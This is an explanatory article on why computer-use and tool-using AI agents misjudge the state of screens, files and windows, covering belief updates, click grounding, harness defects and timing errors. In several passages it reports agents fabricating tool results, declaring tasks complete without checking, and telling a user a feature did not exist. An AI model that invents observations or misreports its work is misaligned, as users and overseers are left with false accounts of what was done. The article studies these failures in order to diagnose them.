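# How computer-use and tool-using AI agents misperceive the state of their environment

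## What does it mean for an agent to misperceive its environment?

An AI agent here is a language model joined to software that lets it act on a computer. The model itself only takes in text and images and produces text. The software around it, called the harness, turns some of that text into actions, such as a mouse click or a request to a web service, and passes the results back. Computer-use agents work through a screen, mouse and keyboard, as a person does. Tool-using agents call programs directly, and many products mix the two. In either case, the model's only information about the files and windows it is changing is what the harness sends it. An agent that is wrong about their state can overwrite the wrong file or report that a job is done when nothing has happened.

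### The agent loop

These agents all run the same basic cycle. The agent receives an observation (anything that reaches it about its environment) and chooses an action. The harness executes the action, and the feedback becomes the next observation. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes this cycle for Codex, OpenAI's command-line programming agent. The harness combines the user's request and some standing instructions into a prompt and sends it to the model. The model then either writes a message for the user or requests a tool call, such as a command that lists the files in a folder. If it requests a tool call, the harness runs the tool, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. This can go on for hundreds of calls before the model writes a message.

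A turn ends because of the kind of output the model produced, so a closing message such as "I added the file" ends it whether or not the file is on the disk. The sample code in Anthropic's *Computer use tool*, the developer documentation for screen control with the company's Claude models, works the same way. Its loop returns as soon as a response contains no tool calls, and the comment on that line reads "task complete".

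Anthropic's toolset for screen control has 17 actions, which the developer's own application performs. Only the screenshot and zoom actions need to return an image. A click or typing action can return a short text such as "OK". The model can also request several actions in one response, such as a click, some typing and a screenshot, so it commits to the typing before it can see where the click landed. According to the documentation, the harness should stop the batch when an action fails, but a click on the wrong button may not raise an error.

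### What each channel leaves out

Observations reach an agent through a handful of channels, and each one drops something.

A screenshot shows what a person would see, but not what they would learn by interacting with the interface. Liu, Zhong and Shi (2026), in *TACTILE*, a tool layer for desktop agents, point out that an image can contain the word "Send" without showing whether the word belongs to an enabled button or which control will receive the next keystroke. A screenshot also omits anything scrolled out of view or covered by another window. Small text becomes harder to read when the harness shrinks the image to fit the model's limits, and Anthropic offers the zoom action partly so that the model can read file names and tab titles. Because a screenshot captures a single instant, it also misses a warning that appears half a second later.

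An interface tree is a structured text description of the elements on a page or in an application, such as a button, its name and whether it is enabled. On a web page this is the DOM (document object model), and on a desktop it is usually the accessibility tree, which applications expose for screen readers. The tree supplies much of the information that pixels lack, but Liu and colleagues warn that real applications often expose incomplete or stale trees, and that drawing canvases, remote desktops and image-only controls may need visual methods instead.

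Command output is whatever text a program printed. Many Unix commands print nothing when they succeed, so an agent has to interpret empty output as success, and no command reports on anything outside its own task. Output can also become outdated. If another program moves a file after the agent lists the folder, the old listing stays in the agent's context unchanged.

An API lets one program make requests of another, and its response contains the fields the service's designers chose to return. The response can show that the service accepted a request without showing that it completed the work.

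### Environment state and belief

The environment state is what is true of the screen, files and servers at a given moment. The agent's belief is what its context and outputs represent as true of them. *Understanding Tool-Mediated Interaction Failures in Agentic GUI Software* (Shao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) makes the same distinction in its formal account of software defects.

An agent's "belief" here means what its statements and actions treat as true, with no claim about inner experience. If the model writes that a file is now in the Documents folder and its next command opens the file from there, the agent believes the file is in Documents. Belief could instead be defined by the model's internal activations, which can contain more accurate information than its statements. Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026), in *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, had three open-weight models play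 games with hidden information, including a poker variant, and trained simple linear classifiers on the models' activations. In four of five comparisons, the classifiers recovered the hidden fact, such as an opponent's card, better than the models did when asked in words. The definition here uses outputs because the harness executes them, so they determine what happens to a user's files.

An agent misperceives its environment when its beliefs don't match the environment's state and the mismatch affects what it does. Without the second condition, every irrelevant error would count. For example, getting the wrong time from the clock in the corner of the screen counts as misperception if the agent's task is to send a message at noon, but not if it is renaming photographs.

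How should belief change as observations come in? Decision theory has a standard answer for environments that an agent can only partly observe, and Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, give the classic treatment. The agent holds a probability for every state the world might be in, and after each action it revises them:

$$b'(s') \propto O(o \mid s', a) \sum_{s} T(s' \mid s, a)\, b(s)$$

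Here *s* is a state the world might have been in before the action, *s'* is a state it might be in afterwards, *a* is the action, and *o* is the observation that followed. *b(s)* is the probability the agent gave to *s* beforehand. *T(s' | s, a)* is the probability that the action turns *s* into *s'*, and the sum runs over every possible starting state. *O(o | s', a)* is the probability of receiving that observation if the action led to *s'*. The sign ∝ means "proportional to", so after working out the right-hand side for every *s'*, the agent divides each result by the total to make the new probabilities, *b'(s')*, add up to one. The sum predicts the action's likely result, and multiplying by *O* corrects that prediction using the observation.

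Suppose an agent clicks Save in a text editor, where saving works 95% of the time, and the file was certainly not on the disk before. The prediction step gives a 95% chance that the file is there now. The harness then returns "OK", but it does so whenever it has delivered the click. This observation is equally likely whether or not the editor wrote the file, so the correction step leaves the probability at 95%.

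Now suppose the agent takes a screenshot. The editor shows a dot in its title bar while there are unsaved changes. Assume the dot disappears after 98% of successful saves and, because of a glitch, after 10% of failed ones. If the dot is gone, the probability that the file was saved rises to about 99.5%. If the dot is still there, the probability drops to about 30%. Unlike the "OK", the screenshot is strong evidence of whether the file was saved.

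Language-model agents do not explicitly carry out this calculation. *Belief-State Engine* (Chattopadhayay and Halder, 2026) points out that the usual agent maps a text history to an action and keeps no explicit probabilities over hidden states. Two histories that ought to yield the same probabilities can produce different actions because their wording differs. The history may also be shortened. Bolin explains that Codex replaces a conversation with a shorter stand-in once it passes a set length. According to *Belief Memory* (2026), agents' stored notes lose information too, because they tend to record conclusions drawn from noisy evidence as settled fact. For example, a note that reads "file saved" omits the 5% chance that it wasn't.

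Chattopadhayay and Halder put the formula in a separate module, which computes the probabilities and gives the model only those, never the raw log. This improved results on two tasks, a standard puzzle from the planning literature and a simulated network attack. But the module needs *T* and *O* in advance, over a finite list of states, and nobody has such tables for an ordinary laptop with a mail client and forty browser tabs. For most agents, the formula is a standard for evaluating beliefs. It shows what the evidence supported, and so whether a wrong belief came from bad evidence or from mishandling good evidence. In the example above, an agent that does everything right will still be wrong, by chance, about one in every 200 times it sees the dot disappear.

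### Four places where belief goes wrong

Suppose an agent is asked to save a report as budget.pdf and email it to a colleague. There are four ways it could end up wrong about whether the file exists.

The observation may be false. For example, the disk is full, but the save function returns a success message before it tries to write, or the harness sends a screenshot taken just before an error box appeared. A careful human who saw only this would draw the same conclusion as the agent. In terms of the formula, the agent has assumed an *O* that would be right if the channel were reliable. The fault is in the software and should be fixed there.

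An agent can misread an accurate observation. For example, a screenshot shows a box asking whether to replace an existing budget.pdf, and the model treats the box as confirmation that the file was saved. Agents can also misread text. In *Seeing Isn't Believing*, Wang, Leong and colleagues (2026) studied agents doing household tasks in a text-only simulator and collected 100 cases in which the agent's reasoning ignored what it had just received. They asked each agent a yes-or-no question about the relevant fact at three moments. Before the action, the agent leaned neither way. After the action, but before the result arrived, it leaned strongly towards a wrong answer. After receiving the result in plain words, it shifted only slightly and still favoured the wrong answer.

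An agent may also invent an observation that is missing. For example, the save command returns an empty result because the harness dropped the text, and the model writes that budget.pdf is 48 kilobytes. This is fabrication, a statement about a tool result, a file or an action that no observation supports. A fabricated statement can happen to be true, so it doesn't fit neatly into a definition based on mismatch. In *OSReward* (Sun, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of recorded computer-use runs, annotators failed any run whose answer the agent had not obtained or verified through the environment, even when the answer was correct. That seems right, because an agent that invents a correct answer for one file could be wrong about the next.

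Finally, the agent may never seek the observation. It clicks Save, receives "OK" and starts on the email. It has completed only the prediction step, yet it treats a 95% chance of success as certainty. Anthropic tells developers that Claude sometimes acts this way, and suggests instructing it to take a screenshot after each step and state whether the step succeeded. Kaelbling and colleagues' framework offers a principled way to decide when to check. It does not separate actions that change the world from actions that gather information, since most do some of each. A screenshot is worth taking when what it might show would change the agent's next action, as it would before the agent emails an attachment that may not exist.

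### Failures of other kinds

An agent can have every fact right and still fail because its plan is bad. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) gives two examples involving file permissions. In the first, the system refuses a command, but the agent misses the error and keeps issuing commands that depend on a change that never happened. In the second, the agent applies a blanket permission change without first working out which files should get it. Only the first example involves a misperceived state, since a perfect view of the disk would not have fixed the plan in the second.

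That suggests a test: give the agent the truth and see whether it now acts well. The household experiments included nearly this. When the researchers appended a correct description of the environment to the history in those same 100 cases, success rates rose markedly, so the agents had been capable of the task and the stale belief had stood in the way. (The cases were selected for ignored observations, so the rise says nothing about how often belief is the obstacle in general.)

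Calling a tool that does not exist is also a separate fault from misperception. The survey *LLM-based Agents Suffer from Hallucinations* (Lin, Ning et al., 2025) classifies it under execution and puts perception errors in their own category. The agent is wrong about what it can do, and the harness will normally reject the call with an error. If the agent then reports a result from the rejected call, it has fabricated that result.

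Errors involving buttons and menus are harder to classify. *HalluClear* (2026) counts a non-existent screen element as a perception error, while *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) counts a plan built around a non-existent feature as a planning error. The two are compatible if perception errors are mistakes about what is on the current screen and planning errors are mistakes about what the software can do.

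Misperception does not necessarily explain most failures. In Sun and colleagues' benchmark of 1,019 runs, annotators tagged reasoning and planning errors in 86% of the failed runs. A run could have several tags, so many of these runs may also contain perception errors, and a plan can look foolish because the agent was wrong about the state a few steps earlier. Even so, the figure is a reason not to attribute every failure to misperception.

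### The vocabulary of driving perception

Engineers of automated vehicles have worked on the same gap between state and belief for longer, and they divide the problem into stages. Sensing collects raw data from cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses. Detection finds an object at some position. Classification assigns it a type, such as car, cyclist or pedestrian. Tracking links detections over time into a single object with a position and a speed. These four stages make up the perception stack. Path prediction then uses each tracked object's type and recent movement to estimate where it will go, and planning software chooses what the vehicle does. Errors in early stages can affect later ones. A system that keeps reclassifying an object may also lose the object's history and, with it, any sound estimate of its path, as happened before the fatal 2018 crash in Tempe,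 Arizona. Many trackers implement the belief update with a Kalman filter, which predicts where an object should be, compares that with the new measurement and keeps a running estimate of its own uncertainty, whereas a language-model agent has only its transcript.

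## Why do agents misread screens and interface elements?

A computer-use agent turns a screen into a mouse click in several stages. The harness captures the screen and usually shrinks the image. The model encodes the image, picks a target and outputs coordinates, which the harness converts into a position on the real screen. An error at any stage can put the click in the wrong place. Even an agent that clicks accurately can be wrong about what the page shows.

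### From screen to click

A screenshot can even omit something that is visible on the monitor. Anthropic's *Best practices for computer and browser use with Claude* (2026), a guide for developers, includes the example of some dropdown menus that come from the operating system rather than the web page. A capture of the page leaves them out, so the agent may seem to be failing at the task when the menu it needs is missing from the screenshot.

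The picture then has to fit the model's size limits. Claude models of the 4.6 generation accept at most 1,568 pixels on the longer side and about 1.15 million pixels in total. Opus 4.7 and later models accept 2,576 pixels and about 3.75 million. A 4K monitor has 3,840 × 2,160 pixels, or 8.3 million, so its screenshots are too big for either. Under Anthropic's earlier tool, the company's servers silently shrank oversized screenshots, so the model chose coordinates on a smaller picture than the one the harness had sent. The current toolset instead rejects oversized images with an error, so developers have to shrink each screenshot themselves and record the scaling factor.

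A model divides a screenshot into small squares and turns each one into a list of numbers, called a visual token, which it processes alongside the words of the prompt. Anthropic counts one token for every 28 × 28 pixels, so a 1,280 × 720 screenshot becomes 46 × 26, or 1,196 tokens. Shrinking a 4K screenshot to that size leaves a 16-pixel checkbox about 5 pixels wide, so whether it looks ticked depends on roughly 25 of the 784 pixels in a square.

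Next the model has to find the target of its action, such as the Submit button, in the picture and write its position as ordinary text, for example [512, 742]. Nothing in this format ties the numbers to an element, so a model can name the right button in its reasoning and still write coordinates for a point beside it.

Finally, the harness scales the coordinates back up:

$$x_{\text{screen}} = x_{\text{image}} \times \frac{W_{\text{screen}}}{W_{\text{image}}}$$

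Here *W* is the width of the screen or of the picture, and the vertical coordinate works the same way with heights.

Suppose the harness shrinks a 3,840 × 2,160 screen to 1,280 × 720, a factor of three. An icon 24 pixels wide on the screen is 8 pixels wide in the picture. The model aims for the icon's centre but is off by 5 pixels to one side. The harness multiplies the model's coordinates by three, so the click lands 15 pixels from the centre. The icon's edge is only 12 pixels from its centre, so the click misses.

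This click missed because the harness shrank the picture, not because of the multiplication. Shrinking the picture made the icon smaller, but the model's error, measured in the pixels it sees, may not shrink with it. In the small picture, the click was already 5 pixels from the icon's center, and the icon's half-width was 4. The multiplication then enlarged the error and the icon by the same factor. A larger picture therefore helps. Newer Claude models accept a picture of this shape up to about 2,576 × 1,449 pixels, which reduces the factor to about 1.5. The same 5-pixel error then becomes about 7.5 pixels on the screen, and the click hits the icon.

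If a harness doesn't scale click coordinates from a reduced screenshot back up to the full screen, every click lands too far up and to the left, and the error grows with distance from the top-left corner. For example, a button in the middle of the small screenshot, at (640, 360), belongs at (1920, 1080) on the screen, but the click goes to (640, 360). Apple's Retina displays can cause a similar error, because their screenshots have twice the resolution of the coordinates the system uses for clicks. Anthropic's troubleshooting advice treats a consistent offset as a sign of a scaling fault, which correct arithmetic fixes completely. When clicks land in the right area but still miss, the cause is probably a tiny target, lost detail or a distorted image.

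For tiny targets, Anthropic recommends letting the model zoom in before it clicks, enlarging the interface, or using the keyboard. Cutting the screenshot into tiles and drawing a coordinate grid over it gave no consistent improvement in the company's tests. Understanding a task and clicking accurately are partly separate skills, so extra reasoning helps only up to a point. On the 4.6 models, the maximum effort setting was no more accurate than the high one, and Opus 4.6, the stronger reasoner, clicked less precisely than Sonnet 4.6, though Opus 4.7 roughly caught up with Sonnet. *AgentSynth* (Xie, Xu and colleagues, 2025), a system for generating computer-use tasks, addressed the same gap by having GPT-4.1 plan each action and pass its description to a second model that was better at finding the exact pixels.

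### Missing the button and misreading the page

Grounding means linking an intended target to the right element or coordinates. The simplest grounding error is the near miss, where the agent picks the right button but clicks beside it. Xie and colleagues saw this often in the 2025 models they tested. The agents correctly chose the Save button or a certain browser tab but missed it, and sometimes clicked an advertisement or covered up the window they were working in. They also tended to repeat the same bad click several times.

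An agent can also mistake one element for another, even if its click lands exactly where it aimed. Xie and colleagues' agents mistook pop-ups and advertisements for part of the task's interface. *EntWorld* (Mo, Bai and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 1,756 information-lookup tasks in six business programs, describes an agent that misidentified an element's type in the IT-service program iTOP and strayed from the intended path. EntWorld agents choose an element by its number and the software looks up its position, so poor aim can't explain that error.

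An agent can misread the state of a page without misclicking. It may believe that a dialog has closed when it is still open, that a different tab is selected, or that a greyed-out button will respond. In another of Mo and colleagues' cases, an agent using EspoCRM, a program for managing customer records, had everything it needed on the screen after its fifth interaction, but it misperceived the page and carried on. After its last action, it overlooked the key information again and gave a wrong answer. Xie and colleagues describe agents that repeatedly tried to save a file they had already saved.

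Some of these errors are easier to notice than others. When a click narrowly misses its target, the next screenshot often looks the same as the last one, which suggests the click did nothing. When an agent clicks the wrong element, the screen usually changes, and the change can be mistaken for progress. When an agent misreads the state of a page, the click log may look normal, so finding the error requires comparing what the model wrote about the page with what the page showed.

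### How often each error occurs

Choi, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *Naive Visual Memory is Not Enough*, tried to count such failures. They sorted them into four categories:

- **Cognitive failure:** the agent misunderstands the goal, the next step or the condition for success. This includes stopping too early and assuming that a failed action worked.
- **Visual state misunderstanding:** the agent misreads the visible screen, for example by treating a closed dropdown as open or the wrong object as selected.
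- **Hidden operation blindness:** the right action lies behind a menu, shortcut or settings page that is not yet visible, and the agent doesn't find it.
- **Grounding error:** the agent intends the right visible target and the right kind of action, but the click or drag misses.

The agent was GPT-5.4-mini, a smaller OpenAI model, working from screenshots. It attempted 316 desktop tasks from the OSWorld benchmark and 50 web tasks from WebForge, with up to 50 steps per task. On a third benchmark, AgentNetBench, it predicted the next action from recorded screenshots, so an early mistake could not affect later steps.

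A language-model judge built on Codex then read the instructions, reasoning, actions and screenshots, and gave each failed task or step one or more labels. It was supposed to use "grounding error" only if the agent's reasoning named the right target, and "visual state misunderstanding" only if there was evidence that the agent's understanding of the screen differed from what was actually there. Choi and colleagues don't report comparing the judge's labels with human ones.

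The most common label varied with the software. On WebForge, grounding errors appeared in 70.0% of tasks, which Choi and colleagues attribute to dense pages full of small targets, while hidden operations affected only 8.0%. On AgentNetBench, visual state misunderstanding was most common, at 45.1% of steps. On OSWorld, cognitive failure was most common at 82.6%, followed by visual state misunderstanding at 73.1%, hidden operation blindness at 67.1% and grounding error at 27.5%.

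These percentages are shares of all tasks, not just failed ones. The agent scored 18.3% on OSWorld, so the "cognitive failure" label applied to practically every task it failed and explains little about why it failed them. By the same arithmetic, roughly nine in ten failed tasks contained a misread screen and about one in three contained a grounding error. The 73.1% is the share of tasks with at least one misreading in a run of up to 50 steps. It does not mean that the agent misread most screens, and there is no evidence that the misreadings caused the failures.

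Choi and colleagues then gave the agent a visual memory, meaning screenshots from earlier recorded runs of similar tasks, which the harness retrieved and added to the prompt. They compared whole screenshots with crops, and both with their own system, AGMem. AGMem crops each stored picture to the region that changed after an action and retrieves only examples that suit the current subtask. It also has a detector that blocks an action when the agent seems to be in an erroneous state and fetches examples of recovery instead. On OSWorld the results were:

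| | No memory | Whole screenshots | Crops only | AGMem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cognitive failure | 82.6% | 75.0% | 72.4% | 67.1% |
| Visual state misunderstanding | 73.1% | 69.6% | 68.3% | 32.3% |
| Hidden operation blindness | 67.1% | 78.8% | 60.3% | 52.5% |
| Grounding error | 27.5% | 36.1% | 32.1% | 22.5% |
| Task success | 18.3% | 20.4% | 25.8% | 27.2% |

Whole screenshots helped a little with understanding the task and hardly at all with reading the screen. The drop from 73.1% to 69.6% is 11 tasks out of 316, and more than half of it could come from the agent failing fewer tasks overall. The agent also got worse at hidden operations and grounding. Choi and colleagues attribute this to full screenshots filling the prompt with irrelevant elements that distract the model. In one task, the agent had to add a "Dissolve" transition to a slide, and the control sat behind a small sidebar icon.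 A whole remembered screenshot could suggest the right route, but the icon was one small detail among many, and a crop of the sidebar made it easier to find.

Memory can also cause errors. The judge's instructions include a fifth label for cases where an agent carries details of a remembered task into the current one, such as when it keeps opening a code editor while it should be working in LibreOffice.

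Visual misunderstanding fell from 68.3% with crops alone to 32.3% with the full system, yet task success rose by only 1.4 points. Perhaps many of the misreadings were harmless, or the tasks failed for other reasons. The judge may also have been unreliable. Choi and colleagues credit the narrower retrieval for the fall in misunderstanding, but the full system also adds the error detector, so the comparison can't separate their effects. On WebForge, no version of the memory raised success above 2%, which is one task in 50.

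### Reading the screen through expectations

In *Are We There Yet?*, Kodandaram, Reddy and colleagues (2026) used human labellers and tasks from everyday use. Eight blind people who normally use screen readers spent three weeks giving an agent plain-language commands in 12 Windows programs, most often Word, Excel, PowerPoint and OneNote. GPT-5 completed 52.5% of the 1,258 commands. Four annotators performed the tasks themselves to establish the necessary steps, then reviewed the agent's recorded runs. They agreed closely, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.84, where 1 is perfect agreement.

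Of GPT-5's 597 unsuccessful attempts, 24.6% contained a grounding error. Kodandaram and colleagues use the term more broadly than Choi and colleagues do, to cover both coordinates that miss the intended element and controls that the agent made up or put in the wrong place. For example, when asked to protect a document with a password, the model gave the command's location as Word's Home tab instead of the Review tab.

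At every step, the agent received a screenshot and the interface tree, which gave the names and positions of the exposed controls in text. In 17.1% of the failures, it still followed a procedure familiar from training that did not suit the program in front of it. When a user wanted to insert a comment in Word, the model went to the Review tab, as Microsoft's documentation advises, although the option was available under Home. It also applied Word procedures in OneNote, where some of them failed. A model that has read thousands of descriptions of Word has strong expectations about what a Word window contains, and it can follow those expectations over what the window actually shows. The agents in Wang and colleagues' household simulator similarly held on to an expected result after reading that it was false.

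Hidden paths accounted for 21.4% of the failures. The agent could set Word's margins to "narrow", a choice in the Margins menu, but failed when custom margins required it to open a dialog and fill in several fields. It once told the user that no matching option existed. Reading the visible pixels more closely would not have revealed the dialog, so the agent had misjudged what the software can do. A sighted person could glance through the menu and see that the agent was wrong, but a screen-reader user has to step through the items one by one.

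In 10.2% of the failures, the agent lost track of where it had been. One command was to create a new sheet in Excel and then return to the previous one. The agent created the sheet but could not identify which one had been active before. The current screenshot may not show this, in which case the agent has to remember it from an earlier observation. In another run, the agent created a new sheet, did not recognise that it had finished, and kept adding more.

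### Pixels and interface trees

Mo and colleagues measured how much the tree contributes by training an agent, EntAgent-RL, on business software and testing it with different inputs. It completed 15.6% of the tasks from screenshots alone, 35.2% from the tree alone and 53.7% with both. The low score on screenshots may partly reflect an unfamiliar input, because they had trained the agent on screenshots and page text together. But the open model they built the agent from, Qwen2.5-VL-32B, did worse with both inputs (22.3%) than with the tree alone (27.2%).

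With the tree, the model doesn't have to judge from a shade of grey whether a button is disabled. But according to Mo and colleagues, the gaps that Liu and colleagues warned of are common in older business programs. Even the smallest useful part of a tree can also run to tens of thousands of tokens, and an agent can overlook a line in text that long just as it can overlook a label on a screen.

Newer models have made screenshots alone far more workable. Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard*, which reproduces the benchmark team's official results, listed Claude Fable 5 with a score of 86.0% in August 2026, without the interface tree. The best agent system on the full leaderboard reached 90.2%. These scores aren't directly comparable with the 18.3% that GPT-5.4-mini scored in Choi and colleagues' study, because OSWorld-Verified is a repaired version of the benchmark used there, and Fable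 5 had 100 steps per task where GPT-5.4-mini had 50. Still, an agent could hardly complete 86% of such tasks from screenshots if it seriously misread the screen in three-quarters of them. Choi and colleagues' percentages describe a small model and don't carry over to the best ones.

### What the scores measure

In a grounding benchmark such as ScreenSpot-Pro, the model receives a screenshot and a short instruction and must pick a point on the screen. The answer is correct if the point falls inside the target's bounding box. ScreenSpot-Pro uses high-resolution screenshots from professional software. In a whole-task benchmark such as OSWorld, the agent receives a running computer and a task, and is graded on the outcome.

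The headline scores for models released in the second half of 2026 measure performance on whole tasks and don't record whether a failure came from a misread screen, a bad plan or a stray click. OSWorld 2.0, a harder successor to the original, gives partial credit for each checkpoint an agent passes. AnotherWrapper's *OSWorld 2.0 (Strict)* defines a stricter score that counts a task only if every checkpoint passes. Steel.dev, which keeps a leaderboard of published results, lists Claude Fable 5.1 at 77.9% with partial credit and 41.7% strict, on a run with modified tasks and grading. Simular's agent Sai scored 73.0% and 28.25%. OpenAI reports 72.6% for GPT-6 Astra at about 40 minutes per task, compared with 65.7% at about 75 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol. The leading agents thus do most of the work but complete fewer than half of the tasks without a fault.

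An agent can score high on single-click tests and still misread the state of a page, because these tests barely test that skill. The instruction names a target that is on the screen, so the model never has to decide whether clicking is the right thing to do. A greyed-out Save button occupies the same box as a working one, and a model that can't tell them apart would still get full marks for clicking it. Choi and colleagues count a mistake as a "grounding error" only when the agent intended the right target, so perfect aim would eliminate grounding errors but not misread screens. Kodandaram and colleagues' agent had the positions of exposed controls in text, and it still looked for commands under the wrong tab.

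Accurate clicking still matters, as the WebForge tasks show, and small errors add up over a long task. An agent that hits 98% of its targets has only about a 45% chance of hitting 40 in a row, but it doesn't need to if it notices each miss on the next screenshot and tries again. Noticing a miss requires reading the page, which a single-click test doesn't measure. A whole-task test measures it only indirectly, because a grader that inspects the finished files will also pass an agent that misread a dialog if the mistake didn't affect those files.

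## When does the connecting software give the agent a false picture?

An agent can read a screenshot correctly, reason soundly from it and click exactly where it aimed, and still fail because its harness left something out. Shao and colleagues describe a case in which a user asked UI-TARS-desktop, an open-source desktop agent, to send a greeting on WhatsApp. The agent minimised its main window but kept a small transparent status window on top of the desktop. It typed the greeting successfully because nothing covered the text field. But when it clicked at the send button's coordinates, the operating system delivered the click to the status window instead, so the message was never sent.

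The screenshot showed where the button was, but not which window would receive a click there. A person working from the same picture would probably have clicked in the same place. A harness that checked which window was on top could have prevented the error, while better image recognition would not have helped the model much.

### Harness faults and model faults

To say where such an error arose, it helps to separate the steps between the environment and the model. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Fail*, write them as:

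$$o_t = \text{Observe}(x_t, \mu_t), \qquad c_t = \text{Context}(g, o_{\le t}, \mu_t), \qquad y_t \sim M(\cdot \mid c_t)$$

Here *x_t* is the raw signal from the environment at step *t*, such as the full output of a command, and *μ_t* is whatever the harness has stored about the session. The harness turns *x_t* and *μ_t* into an observation, *o_t*. It then combines the user's goal *g*, the observations so far and *μ_t* into the context, *c_t*, from which the model *M* produces its output, *y_t*.

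A workable rule is to blame the harness if a careful human given only the context *c_t* would have made the same mistake, and the model if *c_t* held enough information to avoid it, as when a model misreads a correct screenshot. The harness can also change an action before carrying it out. For example, the desktop agent autoMate replaces a requested scroll of 200 pixels with one of 500, so the model is wrong about how far it scrolled.

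Changing the harness can affect an agent's performance as much as changing the model. Zhang and colleagues ran the same models on the same tasks with four different harnesses. On LOCA-Bench, which tests planning over long contexts, MiniMax M3 scored 87.0 out of 100 with the Codex harness and 12.7 with one called Pi CLI. On a set of 45 software-repair tasks, though, the same model did worse with Codex (30.6) than with OpenCode (62.8). The harnesses differ in their prompts, tools and stopping rules as well as in what they show the model, so we can't tell from these scores how much of the difference comes from false observations.

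### The MALVA study

Shao and colleagues used issue reports to look for faults in 40 open-source applications in which a language model operates a graphical interface: 16 for the web, 17 for desktops and 7 for phones. Users and developers had filed about 2,000 reports. Keyword filters, a language-model classifier and a manual review reduced these to 208 candidates, half of them closed issues and half still open.

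The researchers examined the developers' discussions and fixes for the closed issues. For the open ones, they wrote 62 tasks and ran each 20 times. They confirmed 99 defects this way. They then searched the other 39 applications for each defect, counting a match only if they could reproduce the failure. That brought the total to 335 failures, which make up a library called MALVA.

Shao and colleagues trace the failures to three root causes:

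| Root cause | Share of failures | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| State representation | 26.3% (88) | The harness builds its account of the screen from missing, wrong, outdated or incomplete evidence |
| State transition | 55.5% (186) | The harness moves to the next step although that step is invalid, the target isn't ready or the task is making no progress |
| Synchronisation | 18.2% (61) | The harness reports a status that no longer matches the environment, or keeps using a session or window that has gone |

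Many of the state transition failures are not misperceptions. One agent, pywinassistant, crashes if the model writes "x=331 y=79" without a comma. Another can put more than 530,000 tokens of web page into a prompt limited to 128,000. In either case the agent may have had no false belief about the page. A loop in computer_use_ootb is closer to a misperception. The agent opened a dropdown menu, but taking a screenshot closed it before the agent could choose an option. The agent kept reopening the menu, and no part of the harness detected the lack of progress. The state representation and synchronisation failures fit the definition of misperception best, and together they make up 44.5% of the library.

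Incorrect behaviour appeared in 86.6% of the failures. In 119 of them, just over a third of the library, the software behaved wrongly without a crash or any other signal that stopped the run, so users are most likely to miss these failures.

These counts show how widespread defects are in code, not how often users encounter them, because a defect counts once per application whether it ruins every run or one in a thousand. About 70% of the 335 came from the search through the other applications, so mistakes that are easier to recognise in unfamiliar code add more to the total. The researchers also excluded failures that appeared in only a few runs because of unstable environments. That makes sense for a library of reproducible defects, but it may have removed some timing faults and made the 18.2% too low.

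The applications were also young and mostly small. Of the 40, 63% were less than a year old, and the median had 438 GitHub stars, a rough measure of popularity. The best-supported finding is that these defects are common in this kind of software, since 90% of the applications had at least two types.

### Partial and outdated observations

Clevrr-Computer, another desktop agent in the library, has a function that is supposed to look up the screen size but always returns 1920×1080. Suppose the monitor is really 2560×1440 and the model needs to click a button three-quarters of the way across. The model correctly calculates three-quarters of 1,920 as 1,440, but on the real screen that position is only 56% of the way across, so the click lands far to the left of the button. A developer who tests on a 1920×1080 monitor will never see the fault.

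SeeAct, a web agent, needed a table column named "topics", which a person could have reached by scrolling the table sideways. Its observation covered only the visible part of the table, so the agent repeatedly and wrongly concluded that nothing on the page matched its target, and then it stopped. The software is less clearly at fault here than in Clevrr-Computer, because a careful agent that noticed a scroll bar might have tried scrolling.

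Outdated information can be harder to detect, because it was once correct. Many harnesses send both an interface tree and a screenshot, and the page may change between the two captures. In *Do GUI Agents Believe Their Eyes?*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) collected 42 clear cases of this from 11 live websites, with tickers, clocks and counters that had changed by the time of the screenshot. They gave four open-weight models both sources and asked what the screen showed. The models reported the outdated value from the tree in 38% to 88% of cases. Given only the screenshot, the same models were right at least 94% of the time on the larger set of web mismatches that included these cases, so an inability to read the screenshots doesn't explain the errors.

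Trees can also list elements that aren't on the screen. Human annotators found at least one such element on 37.4% of the screens in a large Android collection. When Zhang and colleagues tested 114 elements that two people had confirmed as absent, three of the models called them visible in 75% to 99% of cases. The fourth did so in 19%, although it was among the worst at the tickers and clocks.

By the context test, the models are at fault here, since their input included the correct value. People given a screenshot and a conflicting tree followed the tree only 3% of the time. But the harness created the conflict and didn't indicate which source was newer. The four models were small by current standards, with 7 to 30 billion parameters. The larger GPT-5.4 showed the same tendency when the researchers deliberately altered the trees. In cases it could read correctly from the screenshot, it followed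 the altered tree 51% of the time. That fell to 5% after the researchers told it to treat the screenshot as authoritative.

### Mistimed observations

Some observations are accurate but come at the wrong moment. In the computer-use software cua, the tool for pressing keys returns "success" as soon as it has sent the key press, before the operating system has redrawn the screen. The next screenshot then shows the screen as it was beforehand. A model that receives both could reasonably conclude that the key press did nothing and try again. If the key switches a setting on and off, the second press undoes the first. (Some harnesses go further and let a model answer before its tool has run at all, which leads to fabricated results.)

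*Don't Sleep, Keep Watch* (Su, Shao and colleagues, 2026) calls a screenshot like this a premature observation. It distinguishes this from a stale action, where the screenshot was fine but the screen changed while the model was deciding what to do. In one example, an agent playing a colour-matching game chose the cyan square. The squares rotated during the 5.8 seconds the model took to produce its click, so the click would have hit an orange square.

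Xu (2026), in *Temporal UI State Inconsistency in Desktop GUI Agents*, measured an average of 6.51 seconds between screenshot and action when Claude Opus 4.6 worked on ten OSWorld tasks. A web page keeps running its own scripts and timers during that delay, so it can change before the agent acts. Even a very fast agent would face some risk of this, because the browser offers no way to check the page and click on it in a single indivisible step (*Atomicity for Agents*, 2026).

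Su and colleagues ran 100 tasks from OSWorld-Verified three times each, using the standard harness, which waits a fixed time after every action. With the larger of their two models, 9.6% of steps involved a premature observation and 17.4% a stale action, judging by screen recordings. They then added a small model that monitors the screen continuously. It signals the harness when the screen has settled and cancels clicks whose targets have changed. Premature observations fell to 2.6% of steps and stale actions to 8.3%.

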